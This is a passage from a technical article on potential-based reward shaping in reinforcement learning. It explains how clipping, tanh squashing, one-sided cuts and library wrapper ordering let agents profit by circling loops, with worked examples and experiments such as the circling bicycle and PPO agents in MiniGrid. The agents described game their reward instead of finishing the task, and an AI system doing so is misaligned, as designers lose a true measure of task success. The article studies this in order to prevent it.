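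Adjusting the potential can also lower the rewards, but it can make the agent avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-final state to move the shaping rewards up or down together, which can speed up learning. Adding 60 in this example lowers every reward between non-final states by 0.6, exactly as the step cost did. But it lowers the reward for the last step by 60, because the goal's potential has to stay at zero. A goal reward of 10 then produces a combined reward of −49, or −1 after taking the sign. Stepping back and forth between the last two squares forever gives a total of about −0.5, so the agent does better by staying in front of the goal than by entering it. The step cost is therefore the better fix unless the goal's base reward is large enough to offset the drop.

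### Squashing

A smooth curve avoids the jump from −1 to +1. The usual choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is close to $x$ for small rewards and levels off at ±1 for large ones. It leaves a reward of 1 at 76% of its size and a reward of 3 at 33%. On the ring, without base rewards, the lap return is

$$3\tanh(1) - \tanh(3) \approx 2.285 - 0.995 = +1.29.$$

With the usual step cost of 0.1, one lap earns about +1.15 under tanh, compared with +1.7 under clipping and −0.4 in base reward. Because tanh is odd, going back and forth between two states still earns nothing. As with clipping, a loop is profitable only if the potential rises in smaller steps than it falls.

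Shrinking the potential helps a great deal. With every potential on the ring multiplied by 0.1, the lap return becomes

$$3\tanh(0.1) - \tanh(0.3) \approx 0.2990 - 0.2913 = +0.008.$$

The potential is ten times smaller, but the lap return is more than 150 times smaller. For small rewards,

$$\tanh(x) \approx x - \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

If the changes in potential around a loop are $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the $x$ terms cancel as they would without any transform, and what remains is

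$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(x_1^3 + \dots + x_L^3\right).$$

When the designer multiplies the potential by $s$, this remainder is multiplied by $s^3$. On the ring, the cubes of the four changes are 1, 1, 1 and −27, so a lap earns about $8s^3$. Another tenfold reduction in $s$ would reduce this to about 0.000008.

Without a step penalty, a lap of the ring earns positive squashed reward at every scale of the potential, whereas clipped rewards cancel exactly once the potential is small enough. In practice, a tiny lap return often doesn't matter, because a step penalty or discounting can outweigh it. With a step penalty of 0.1, circling stops being profitable once the potential is below about 0.39 of its original size. Discounting alone can also make circling worse than going straight to the goal. With the potential multiplied by 0.1, no step penalty, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a goal worth 10, an agent that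 goes straight from A to the goal earns 1.26 in squashed, discounted reward. Doing one lap first adds about 0.0075 but delays the goal by four steps, so the total falls to 1.22. With the original potential, circling forever earns about 32, compared with 3.2 for going straight to the goal.

Squashing is only harmful to the cancellation if it comes before the sum. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, squash estimates of the return instead of individual rewards, using the function

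$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01z.$$

Applying this function to each reward on the ring would give a lap return of $3\sqrt{2} - 4$, or about +0.24. Pohlen and colleagues instead apply it to value estimates. At each update, their algorithm unsquashes the estimate for the next state, adds the unaltered reward, and squashes the total. Because the algorithm adds rewards on their original scale, the shaping terms can still cancel.

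Like the argument about loops, the proof separates multiplication by a positive constant from other strictly increasing functions. Multiplying by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every task. Other strictly increasing functions also leave it unchanged in deterministic tasks, but the proof does not extend to tasks with random outcomes, because the average of squashed returns generally differs from the squashed average return. Squashing the reward at each step can change the optimal policy even in a deterministic task such as the ring.

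### Keeping gains and dropping losses

Some designers remove penalties altogether, for example because they want to encourage an agent without discouraging exploration. The one-sided cut replaces each change in potential $\Delta\Phi$ with $\max(0, \Delta\Phi)$. Around a loop, the total rise $U$ equals the total fall, so the absolute changes add up to $2U$. The cut keeps the rises and removes the falls, which gives

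$$\text{lap return} = U = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum |\Delta\Phi|.$$

Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove this formula for any loop on which the potential is not constant. The ring earns $\frac{1}{2}(1+1+1+3) = 3$ per lap in either direction, whereas with clipping or tanh only one direction gives a positive total. Like the bicycle of 1998, an agent can also profit without a ring, by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring states and collecting the difference in potential on each round trip.

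The amounts can rival the task's own reward. In the grid used by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an agent needs six actions to go to the next square and back, because it has to turn round twice. A potential based on straight-line distance rises by at most 0.118 along the way. Repeated forever at $\gamma = 0.99$, this is worth up to

$$\frac{0.118}{1 - 0.99^6} \approx 2.0,$$

about as much as reaching the goal. Without the cut, one round trip earns at most 0.06, the harmless leftover from discounting. None of the agents that the researchers trained on the one-sided bonus learned their task, and in a progress-only variant that Chen and colleagues tried, agents earned credit more often as training went on but succeeded less often.

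Shrinking the potential reduces the lap return in proportion, but never to zero. A step cost has less effect if the designer cuts the combined reward, because any step with a negative total then counts as zero. On the ring, a cost of 0.1 reduces each gain to 0.9 but doesn't change the fall, so a lap earns 2.7. The cost stops the loop only if it is at least as large as every gain, and then the agent earns nothing for progress either.

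A milder version keeps losses but gives them less weight. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, trained one agent on DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in a simulated 3D world, and passed each reward through the function

$$0.3\,\min(\tanh r,\,0) + 5\,\max(\tanh r,\,0).$$

They called this "optimistic asymmetric clipping". Their settings for single tasks list ordinary clipping at ±1. They applied the function to the tasks' own rewards, so their results don't show what it would do to shaping, but we can calculate it. A gain of 1 becomes +3.81 and a loss of 1 becomes −0.23, so each round trip between potentials 0 and 1 earns +3.58. One lap of the ring earns $5 \times 2.285 - 0.3 \times 0.995$, or about +11.1.

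Although the curve contains tanh, the cubic shrinkage is gone. Near zero, the function multiplies gains by 5 and losses by 0.3, so the linear terms no longer cancel. For small steps, a lap earns about $(5 - 0.3)\,U$, which is proportional to the potential, as with the one-sided cut. With the potential multiplied by 0.1, the ring still earns about +1.4. A single gain can earn at most 5, so a loop with a very large rise in one step can fail to earn a positive total. If no single step raises the potential by more than 16, every loop on which the potential changes earns a positive total.

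The table compares the transforms on loops with no base reward and no discounting.

| Transform | Which loops pay | Lap return on the ring | Does a smaller potential help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive constant | None | 0 | Not needed |
| Capping gains only, at 0.5 | None | −1.5 | Not needed to prevent paying loops |
| Clipping at ±1 | Those where clipping cuts off more in losses than in gains | +2 | Yes, exact cancellation once every step is within the limit |
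| Sign | Those with more steps up than down | +2 | No |
| tanh | Typically those that rise in small steps and fall in larger ones | +1.29 | Yes, the lap return shrinks with the cube of the scale, but not to zero on the ring |
| One-sided cut | Every loop on which the potential changes | +3 | Only in proportion |
| Asymmetric tanh of Espeholt and colleagues | Every loop on which the potential changes, if no single rise exceeds 16 | +11.1 | Roughly in proportion for small steps |

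## Clipping the base reward alone compared with clipping the sum

A designer who wants bounded rewards can clip the base reward first and then add the shaping reward. This leaves the shaping rewards unchanged, so they still cancel around a loop. However, the agent learns a slightly different task, in which a base reward of 1,000 has the same effect as a base reward of 1.

### Three places to put the limit

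For a limit $c$, there are three ways to combine clipping with shaping:

- Base-only clipping uses $\mathrm{clip}(r) + F$.
- Sum clipping uses $\mathrm{clip}(r + F)$.
- Separate clipping uses $\mathrm{clip}(r) + \mathrm{clip}(F)$.

The table applies both ways of clipping to the ring of four states, with a clipping limit of 1, a step cost of 0.1, a goal worth 10 and no discounting. "Finishing at once" means going from A through B, C and D to the goal.

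| Procedure | Each climbing step | D → A | One lap | D → goal | Finishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only clipping | 0.9 | −3.1 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Sum clipping | 0.9 | −1 | +1.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Separate clipping | 0.9 | −1.1 | +1.6 | 0 | 2.7 |

With base-only clipping, an agent that does $n$ laps before entering the goal earns $0.7 - 0.4n$, so it does best to enter the goal at once. With sum clipping it earns $3.7 + 1.7n$, and with separate clipping $2.7 + 1.6n$, so in both cases it does best to circle for as long as time allows. In 100 steps it can fit 24 laps, which earn it a total of 41.1 with separate clipping.

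Finishing at once earns less under base-only clipping than under the other procedures. This doesn't make the goal less attractive to the agent, because it trains under one procedure and compares only the returns available under that procedure.

### Why base-only clipping keeps the guarantee

The 1999 theorem holds for any base reward, including $\mathrm{clip}(r)$, so $\mathrm{clip}(r) + F$ has the same optimal policies as $\mathrm{clip}(r)$. The shaping rewards aren't clipped, so as long as final states have potential zero, they still add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every path from $s_0$ and can't affect which policy is best. On the ring, $\Phi(s_0)$ is zero, so finishing at once earns 0.7 with or without the shaping.

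This guarantee applies to the task whose reward is $\mathrm{clip}(r)$, which may have different optimal policies from the original task. On the ring, the optimal policies are the same, because clipping the goal's reward from 10 to 1 still leaves the goal worth reaching.

Separate clipping loses the guarantee because it changes $F$. On the ring, the clipped shaping rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which total 2 per lap. If each step costs $k$, with $k$ at most 1, a lap earns $2 - 4k$, so the agent profits from circling whenever $k$ is below 0.5. Under sum clipping, circling is profitable whenever $k$ is below two thirds. At a step cost of 0.6, a lap earns +0.2 under sum clipping and −0.4 under separate clipping.

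Sum clipping and separate clipping differ on the step from D to A, where the step cost doesn't change the reward under sum clipping but is still subtracted under separate clipping. Separate clipping also keeps more of any penalty the designer adds to that step. With an extra penalty of 5, a lap still earns +1.7 under sum clipping, but it drops from +1.6 to +0.7 under separate clipping and from −0.4 to −1.3 under base-only clipping.

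Separate clipping is also safe at a lower limit. If every shaping reward is within the limit, then $\mathrm{clip}(F) = F$, and the procedure is the same as base-only clipping. On the ring, this requires a limit of 3, compared with 3.1 for sum clipping.

Clipping only the base reward doesn't bound the combined reward, which is a practical drawback. On the ring, the critic still has to learn from a reward of −3.1. The step into the goal earned +7 before clipping but now earns −2, because the potential is large compared with the clipped goal reward. The agent's best policy is unaffected, but a learner that has not yet learned the later rewards may treat this step as a mistake.

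The designer can fix both problems by shrinking the potential to match the clipped base reward. With potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each climbing step earns 0.2, the step from D to A earns −1, and entering the goal earns 0.1. A lap still earns −0.4 and finishing at once still earns 0.7. All the rewards are now between −1 and 1, even though the shaping rewards are not clipped.

### What base-only clipping erases

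Clipping only the base reward is the older practice, because researchers clipped game scores before they added shaping rewards. In their 2013 Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on the signs of the rewards but tested them on the unmodified games. The agents still outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Clipping can also fail completely. Pohlen and colleagues give the example of a simplified bowling game in which each episode is one throw and the reward is the number of pins knocked down. If the reward is clipped at 1, knocking down one pin earns as much as knocking down all ten, so any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

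Potential-based shaping can't restore the preference for a strike over a single pin, because it provably leaves the clipped task's optimal policies unchanged. Suppose the designer sets the potential to the number of fallen pins. The throw ends the episode, so the potential after it must be zero, and the shaping adds the same amount to every throw. If the designer broke that rule and kept the potential at the number of fallen pins, a strike would again earn more than a single pin, but only because the shaping reward would be an unclipped copy of the base reward.

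Clipping can even reverse the sign of an average reward. A gamble that gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise averages −9.1. Clipping each reward at ±1 raises the average to 0.8, so an agent would take the gamble every time.

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) describes the effect of clipping as aliasing, because different situations look identical to the agent. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 can come from very different game states, so Castro concludes that clipping makes the rewards only partially observable.

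How much this matters depends on the game. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 25, according to the paper, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1.

Pop-Art is an alternative to clipping that leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network learns to predict, using a running estimate of their mean and spread. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the original units.

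The researchers trained Double DQN, an improved version of the 2013 algorithm, on 57 games, comparing agents that used clipping, Pop-Art, or neither. They measured the size of the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the network. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical gradient size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude and Pop-Art to less than two.

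After 200 million frames of training, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale set by human and random play, the median difference in score was only +0.4%, but the mean was +34% because clipping made a large difference in some games.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent, which pursued ghosts no more than pellets. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher in the long run. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level, which earned it many points, while the clipped agent followed a safer strategy of ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a discount factor of 0.99 was partly responsible, because it made both agents optimize only for the next dozen or so seconds.

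The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the standard agent also clipped its prediction errors, and Pop-Art changed how the network learned as well as the rewards it received. The ghost hunting is better evidence than the average scores because clipping should discourage that behavior in particular.

Some newer algorithms may not need sign rewards. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) trained two policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, on Atari games. They avoided sign rewards because these might not match a game's true rewards, and they found that sign rewards had no advantage over dividing rewards by a running estimate of the returns' spread.

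Taking the sign of each reward also changes fractional rewards, which clipping at ±1 leaves alone. On the ring, the sign of the base reward is −1 for each ordinary step and +1 for entering the goal, so going straight to the goal earns $-3 + 1 = -2$. If A also had an exit with a base reward of −1, the agent would do better to take it immediately, for a total of −1. In the original task, the goal route is better, earning 9.7 compared with −1 for the exit. Clipping at ±1 would preserve that order, with 0.7 for the goal route and −1 for the exit.

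### Loops that the score already contains

Clipping only the base reward can also create a loop that yields a positive total reward. Suppose a game gives the player 1 point for each of three coins, then takes away 3 points when the player resets the coins. The base reward for a lap is $1 + 1 + 1 - 3 = 0$. After clipping at ±1, it is $1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = +2$, the same as the total of the clipped shaping rewards in the ring.

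The objection is correct, but the potential doesn't cause this loop. Without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to zero over a lap for any potential, so the lap earns +2 with or without shaping. With discounting, shaping can slightly change what a lap earns, but it still can't change which policy is optimal for the clipped score.

When only the base reward is clipped, the designer can therefore check the task's own scoring once. Clipping can make a loop profitable only if the loop has gains on some steps and a loss beyond the limit on another. If no step loses points, a loop that earned nothing has zero reward on every step, and clipping leaves those rewards at zero. Tasks that give a reward only at the goal are also safe, as are tasks that add a small fixed penalty per step. When the sum is clipped, the designer has to repeat the check after every change to the potential.

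Sum clipping can do better than base-only clipping. In the coin game, suppose the potential is 0 at the start and falls to −1, −2 and −3 as the player collects the coins. The shaping rewards are then −1, −1, −1 and +3, so the combined reward is zero on every step. Sum clipping leaves these zeros unchanged and the loop earns nothing, whereas base-only clipping still gives it +2. But this potential cancels the reward for collecting coins, so it would be a strange choice for a designer who wanted to guide the player towards them.

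### How software clips the sum by accident

In most reinforcement learning software, the designer doesn't write $\mathrm{clip}(r + F)$ directly, but the order of two lines of code can produce it. *Reward Wrappers* documents the mechanism in Gymnasium, a widely used library that gives different tasks a common interface. A wrapper is a layer of code around a task that changes what the task sends to the agent. Designers can nest wrappers, and each outer wrapper receives the output of the one inside it.

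Suppose a designer has written a wrapper called `PotentialShaping` that adds $F$ to the reward. The following order produces sum clipping:

```python
env = PotentialShaping(env)
env = ClipReward(env, min_reward=-1, max_reward=1)
```

Swapping the lines produces base-only clipping:

```python
env = ClipReward(env, min_reward=-1, max_reward=1)
env = PotentialShaping(env)
```

Both versions contain the same components and run without an error. Gymnasium's documentation could add to the confusion, because it describes a reward wrapper as acting on the reward "returned by the base environment". That is the task's own reward only if there is no other reward wrapper inside. The *Wrappers* documentation for Sinergym, a library for controlling energy use in buildings, tells users to be careful about the order of wrappers, because nested wrappers may alter each other's inputs and outputs.

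Gymnasium lists three reward wrappers. `ClipReward` applies a lower and an upper bound, `NormalizeReward` rescales rewards without clipping them, and `TransformReward` applies any function the user supplies. None of them reduces rewards to their signs by default, though a user could do this with `TransformReward`. Gymnasium's *Release Notes*, whose newest entry is version 1.3.0 from April 2026, record no removal of these wrappers since version 1.0.

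The bounds in `ClipReward` don't have to be symmetric. An example in the release notes uses −1 and 3. These bounds are harmless in the example's task, which gives a reward of 1 per step, but they would be a bad choice for shaping rewards. An agent going back and forth between states with potentials of 0 and 3 would earn $3 - 1 = +2$ per round trip.

The `AtariWrapper` in Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made learning algorithms, bundles the usual preprocessing for Atari games (*Atari Wrappers*). Its default setting, `clip_reward=True`, replaces each reward with its sign. If the designer puts the shaping wrapper inside `AtariWrapper`, the agent learns from the sign of $r + F$.

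Turning off `clip_reward` doesn't make the inner position safe, because two other default settings interfere with the shaping. The wrapper repeats each action for four frames and adds up the rewards. An inner shaping wrapper calculates $F$ on every frame, so over frames with potentials $\Phi_0, \dots, \Phi_4$ the agent receives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}(\gamma\Phi_{i+1} - \Phi_i) = \gamma\Phi_4 - \Phi_0 - (1-\gamma)(\Phi_1 + \Phi_2 + \Phi_3).$$

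The first two terms are the correct shaping reward for one decision by the agent. The third is an error that is zero only when there is no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stands still at a potential of −50 gets 2 per decision instead of the correct 0.5. If it stands still forever, its discounted return is 200 instead of 50.

`AtariWrapper` also ends the training episode whenever the player loses a life, even if the game continues. A shaping wrapper inside it doesn't receive the signal that the episode has ended, so it uses the potential of the next game state instead of zero, which breaks Grześ's rule for final states. Castro notes that the default for this setting differs between libraries (on in Stable-Baselines3, off in Gymnasium), so moving code between them can introduce the error.

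Putting the shaping wrapper outside `AtariWrapper` avoids all three problems, as long as the shaping wrapper sets the potential to zero when an episode ends. But `AtariWrapper` passes on only a small grey image of the screen, which may not contain what the potential needs, such as the player's exact position. The designer can send that information through the extra data that the task returns at each step.

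`VecNormalize`, another wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, also clips rewards. As of April 2024, it divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result at ±10 by default. It wraps a group of tasks that run in parallel, so a shaping wrapper written for a single task always sits inside it. `VecNormalize` therefore clips the rescaled sum of the base and shaping rewards, unless the designer changes the settings.

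The limit of 10 is much less likely than sign rewards to let an agent gain reward by going in circles. Suppose an agent keeps circling a loop with no base reward, where the potential rises in many equal steps and then falls in one. The running sum traces a sawtooth, so the fall is about $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times the sum's standard deviation, far within the limit. Discounting makes the fall larger relative to the standard deviation on very long laps, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the fall reaches the limit only when a lap takes about 4,800 steps.

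The limit could still clip a fall that happens early in training or only rarely, because the standard deviation would then mostly reflect smaller rewards. Aitchison and Sweetser used a stricter limit of ±5 after a similar rescaling and found that rewards exceeded it extremely rarely, especially after the first million frames. Their rewards were game scores without potential-based shaping, so the result supports the general point but doesn't test it on shaping rewards.

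The `get_original_reward` function in `VecNormalize` returns the reward that entered the wrapper, which is $r + F$ if the shaping happened inside the wrapped environment. To monitor how well the agent is doing at the task itself, the designer then has to record $r$ before adding $F$.

Keeping the two rewards separate also makes it harder to clip the wrong one. MO-Gymnasium's *Wrappers* documents a way to do this for tasks with several rewards. A designer can return $r$ and $F$ as two numbers, clip only $r$ with `MOClipReward`, and then add them with `LinearReward`, giving each a weight of 1. The code then specifies which reward is clipped, and the agent receives $\mathrm{clip}(r) + F$.

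## When an agent learns to repeat the loop

A loop can pay without any agent ever circling it. Farming means repeating a loop for its reward instead of doing the task, and it needs four conditions:

- The agent can reach the loop and go round it repeatedly.
- A lap earns a positive total after base costs.
- Repeating the lap earns more than finishing the task, given the discount factor and the time limit.
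- The agent finds the loop while exploring, and its learning algorithm credits the steps of the loop with what they lead to.

A designer can use arithmetic to check every condition except the last before training starts. The last condition, that the agent finds the loop and credits it with the reward, depends on the algorithm and partly on luck.

### When circling beats finishing

The earlier ring of four states has potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a penalty of 0.1 per step, a reward of 10 at the goal and a limit of ±1 on the combined reward. The agent starts at A and can step from D back to A, so it can reach the loop and repeat it. If D led only to the goal, the same clipped rewards would do no harm.

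With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards are slightly smaller than in the undiscounted version:

| Step | Combined reward | Clipped | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.890 |
| B → C | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.871 |
| C → D | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.9801 | 0.853 |
| D → A | −3.1 | −1 | 0.9703 | −0.970 |
| **One lap** | | | | **1.64** |
| D → goal, instead of D → A | 7 | 1 | 0.9703 | 0.970 |

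Going straight to the goal earns $0.890 + 0.871 + 0.853 + 0.970 \approx 3.58$. Circling forever earns one lap now, another after four steps, another after eight, and so on:

$$\frac{1.64}{1 - 0.99^4} \approx 41.7.$$

In base reward the order is reversed. Finishing at once is worth 9.41, and circling forever is worth −10.

A positive lap return isn't quite enough for farming, because each lap also delays the reward for finishing. Write $R$ for the lap return, $L$ for the number of steps in a lap and $V$ for the return from finishing at once. Doing one lap first is better when $R + \gamma^L V > V$, or

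$$R > (1 - \gamma^L)\,V.$$

On the ring, the right-hand side is about 0.14, and a lap earns more than ten times that. The agent faces the same comparison each time it returns to A, so if one lap is worth doing and time is unlimited, circling forever is best.

Farming is worthwhile only below a step cost of about 0.627, although a lap's return stays positive up to about 0.653. At a step cost of 0.64, for example, a lap earns +0.04. Finishing at once earns 1.98, and a four-step delay lowers that return by 0.08, so the agent should go straight to the goal.

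The designer could also lower $\gamma$ in both the return and the shaping reward, but finishing becomes better than looping only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.86. At that value, a reward 15 steps away counts for a tenth of an immediate one, which is too steep a discount for most tasks.

Danger has a similar effect. Suppose the episode has a chance $p$ of ending after every step, for instance because the path runs beside a cliff. Each step of delay then multiplies a reward's expected value by $\gamma(1-p)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent should keep circling unless $p$ exceeds about 21%.

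A time limit gives little protection either. From A, going straight to the goal is the best plan only if the limit is below seven steps. With a limit of exactly seven, the agent can do a lap, climb back to D as time runs out, and earn a return of 4.15 without entering the goal.

### How the value of a lap spreads

The arithmetic so far says which policy is best under the clipped reward. An agent has to learn this from single steps. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the best return available after each action in each state. With a learning rate of 1, every step replaces the old estimate by

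$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is here the clipped reward. Start with every estimate at zero, and suppose the agent goes back to A the first time it reaches D.

| Moment | A → B | B → C | C → D | D → A | D → goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first lap | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.12 | 0 |
| After four episodes | 3.58 | 2.72 | 1.86 | −0.12 | 1 |
| After one exploratory step from D to A | 3.58 | 2.72 | 1.86 | 2.55 | 1 |
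| Three laps later | 5.09 | 4.24 | 3.39 | 4.04 | 1 |
| In the limit | 41.7 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 1 |

On the first lap, the agent credits each climbing step with only its own reward, because its estimate for the next state is still zero. It credits the step from D to A with −1 plus the discounted estimate at A, or −0.12. That is lower than its estimate of zero for the untried goal, so the agent enters the goal the next time it reaches D. It earns 1 and keeps entering the goal after that.

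Each later episode carries that 1 back by another state. By the fourth episode, the estimate at A is 3.58, the correct return for finishing at once. The estimate for D → A is still −0.12, because the agent hasn't taken that step since the first lap. If the agent never explores again, it will finish every episode promptly, even though circling would earn a higher return.

If the agent chooses at random on one step in twenty, it steps from D to A on about one visit to D in forty. One such step updates the estimate for D → A to $-1 + 0.99 \times 3.58 = 2.55$, which is more than the 1 for reaching the goal. From then on the agent circles whenever it isn't choosing at random. The higher estimate at D raises the estimate at C on the next lap, at B on the lap after that, and at A on the third, which raises the estimate for D → A again. The estimate at A grows by about 1.5 over the first three laps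 and by slightly less over each following three, until it levels off at 41.7.

In a log of this training run, the agent would appear to learn the task and then forget it. Finding no circling in an early evaluation would not have been evidence that the reward was safe.

### Why the agent meets the dense reward first

The ring is unusual because its goal is one step from the loop. In most tasks that call for shaping, the goal is far away. An example is a corridor with a wall behind the starting square and the goal 12 squares ahead. The agent moves forward or back with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only move forward. It takes $12^2 = 144$ steps on average to reach the goal, 78 forward and 66 back.

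If a one-sided clip rewards forward steps and ignores the others, an agent moving at random collects 78 rewards, on average, before it first reaches the goal. Shaping without the clip would have cancelled 66 of them. A learner that updates after each step, or after each short batch of steps, therefore gets plenty of evidence that moving forward brings a reward and moving back brings no penalty before it learns anything about the goal. It may stop moving at random before it would have reached the goal by chance.

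It is also easier to assign credit to the actions in a short loop than to those in a long route. The agent goes around a six-step loop many times per episode, and the reward arrives within a few steps of the actions that caused it. Credit for reaching a distant goal has to pass back through many value estimates, all of them poor early in training.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave their agent the task of keeping a bicycle upright while driving it to a particular place. The agent earned reward for riding towards the goal, lost none for riding away, and went in circles.

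The bicycle case fits the four conditions well. The agent could circle anywhere it had room. On a circle far from the goal, it rode towards the goal for about half of each lap, and it received no penalty for riding away during the other half. A fall ended the attempt, so an agent still learning to balance was unlikely to reach the goal, but it could earn reward by riding in the right direction for a few seconds.

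The algorithm may also have helped the agent learn to repeat the loop. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), which updates the estimates for a series of recent steps at once, giving less weight to older ones. Credit can then spread around a loop in fewer laps than with the one-state-at-a-time version in the table.

The next year, Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential. The bicycle experiment came before their theorem, so it didn't include a comparison with an agent that received the same guidance in potential-based form.

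### Twenty runs with a one-sided bonus

Khabibullaev and Dandekar made that comparison by training agents on LavaCrossing and on SimpleCrossing, which has a plain wall instead of lava. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and each run lasted three million steps. Every episode had a new map, and the agent had no memory and saw only a seven-by-seven patch of the map.

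The potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. One group of agents received exact potential-based shaping. Another received a bonus equal to the change in potential, clipped on one side, and a baseline group received only the task's own reward. Each group had ten runs on each task. All agents were evaluated on the task's own reward.

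| Final success rate | SimpleCrossing | LavaCrossing |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Exact shaping | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned its task. This is more striking on SimpleCrossing, where agents learned without any help and the bonus prevented them from learning. The researchers had registered in advance a comparison with exact shaping, based on the average success rate over all of training. Compared with exact shaping, the one-sided bonus lowered this rate by 0.90 on SimpleCrossing (p < 0.001) and by 0.45 on LavaCrossing (p = 0.019).

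An agent that fails to learn the task isn't necessarily farming reward, so its behavior has to be checked. When the researchers made the agents always take their most probable action, some state recurred in every episode on one task and in 99.7% of episodes on the other. Once such an agent returns to a state, it repeats the same loop until the episode ends, because it has no memory, its actions aren't random, and the map doesn't change during an episode.

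On its own, though, even a loop rate near 100% is weak evidence that the agents were farming the reward, because the same argument applies to any memoryless agent that fails to finish. In a sample of baseline runs on LavaCrossing, every timeout was also a loop, although there was no bonus to collect. Some agents with exact shaping got stuck in loops too.

The amount of bonus the agents collected is better evidence. In episodes that ran out of time, agents with the one-sided bonus collected 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with exact shaping. Going straight to the goal would raise the potential by only 1 in total.

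These sums also show that the agents must have found loops longer than a round trip between two neighboring squares. That trip takes six actions, four of them turns, so an agent can make 54 trips in a 324-step episode and earn at most about 6.4 without discounting. The agents earned nearly twice that. Longer loops can earn more because they require less turning for each square of progress.

That affects whether circling beats finishing. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets a discounted base reward of about 0.78 and, if it never has to move away from the goal, a discounted bonus of about 0.91, for a total near 1.7. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's estimate of 2.0 for stepping back and forth forever is only a little higher, and few pairs of squares reach that upper limit. But if an agent collects a total bonus of 11.0 at an even rate over the episode, its discounted bonus is about 3.3,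 almost twice the return from finishing.

Lava deaths also suggest that the agent learned to repeat the loop. During the first 500,000 steps on LavaCrossing, 7.7% of episodes with the one-sided bonus ended in lava, about a third of the baseline's share. Dying ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect the bonus it gets on each lap. The researchers treat the loop rates, bonus totals and deaths as exploratory because they fall outside the registered comparisons.

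The training setup probably made the loop easy to learn. PPO in these runs estimated how good an action was from the prediction errors that followed it, weighting each error $0.99 \times 0.95$ times as much as the one before. An error six steps after the action had 69% of full weight, and one 20 steps after had 29%. The critic's estimates can carry credit further, but only after the critic has learned something about the goal.

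The other feature is reward normalization with `VecNormalize`, which divides rewards by the spread of a running sum of rewards. Until an agent first reaches the goal, that sum contains only the bonus. If the designer had made the bonus ten times smaller, the spread would also have been ten times smaller, and the agent would have trained on almost the same numbers. A smaller bonus could still make finishing the better policy, but it would do little to stop the agent from learning the loop before it had reached the goal.

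### What the one-sided runs imply for clipped sums

Khabibullaev and Dandekar clipped the shaping term at zero and then added the base reward. Clipping the sum instead would have given the agents exactly the same signal. The base reward is zero on every step before the goal, including steps into lava, so $\max(0,\, r + \Delta\Phi)$ equals $\max(0,\, \Delta\Phi)$. On the step into the goal, the base reward is positive and the potential rises, so neither version clips anything. The 20 runs are therefore also evidence about one-sided clipping of a summed reward. With a step cost, the two versions would differ, because clipping the sum would erase the cost on every step that moves away from the goal.

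The bonus also differs from exact shaping by leaving out $\gamma$. In these grids, that omission changes the bonus for a step between ordinary squares by at most 0.01, while a step of real progress earns up to 0.118. The missing penalties are therefore much more likely to have caused the failure.

The runs are less informative about clipping on both sides, because a limit of ±1 leaves every loop in these grids unchanged. A test of two-sided clipping would need a potential that rises in small steps and falls by more than the limit in a single step, as on the ring. The experimenter would train one group of agents on $\mathrm{clip}(r+F)$ and another on $\mathrm{clip}(r)+F$, and record lap counts as well as success rates. Given the MiniGrid results, the first group would probably circle if the loop were short and the goal far away. It is harder to predict how often that group would find a loop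 that starts with a long climb, because a random agent completes such a climb less often than it takes two steps back and forth.

### Paying only for the first visit

Some exploration methods cut a difference at zero on purpose and still learn well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, reward an agent for moving from familiar states to new ones. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state during all of training, a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

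$$\max\left(\frac{1}{N(s')} - \frac{1}{N(s)},\ 0\right).$$

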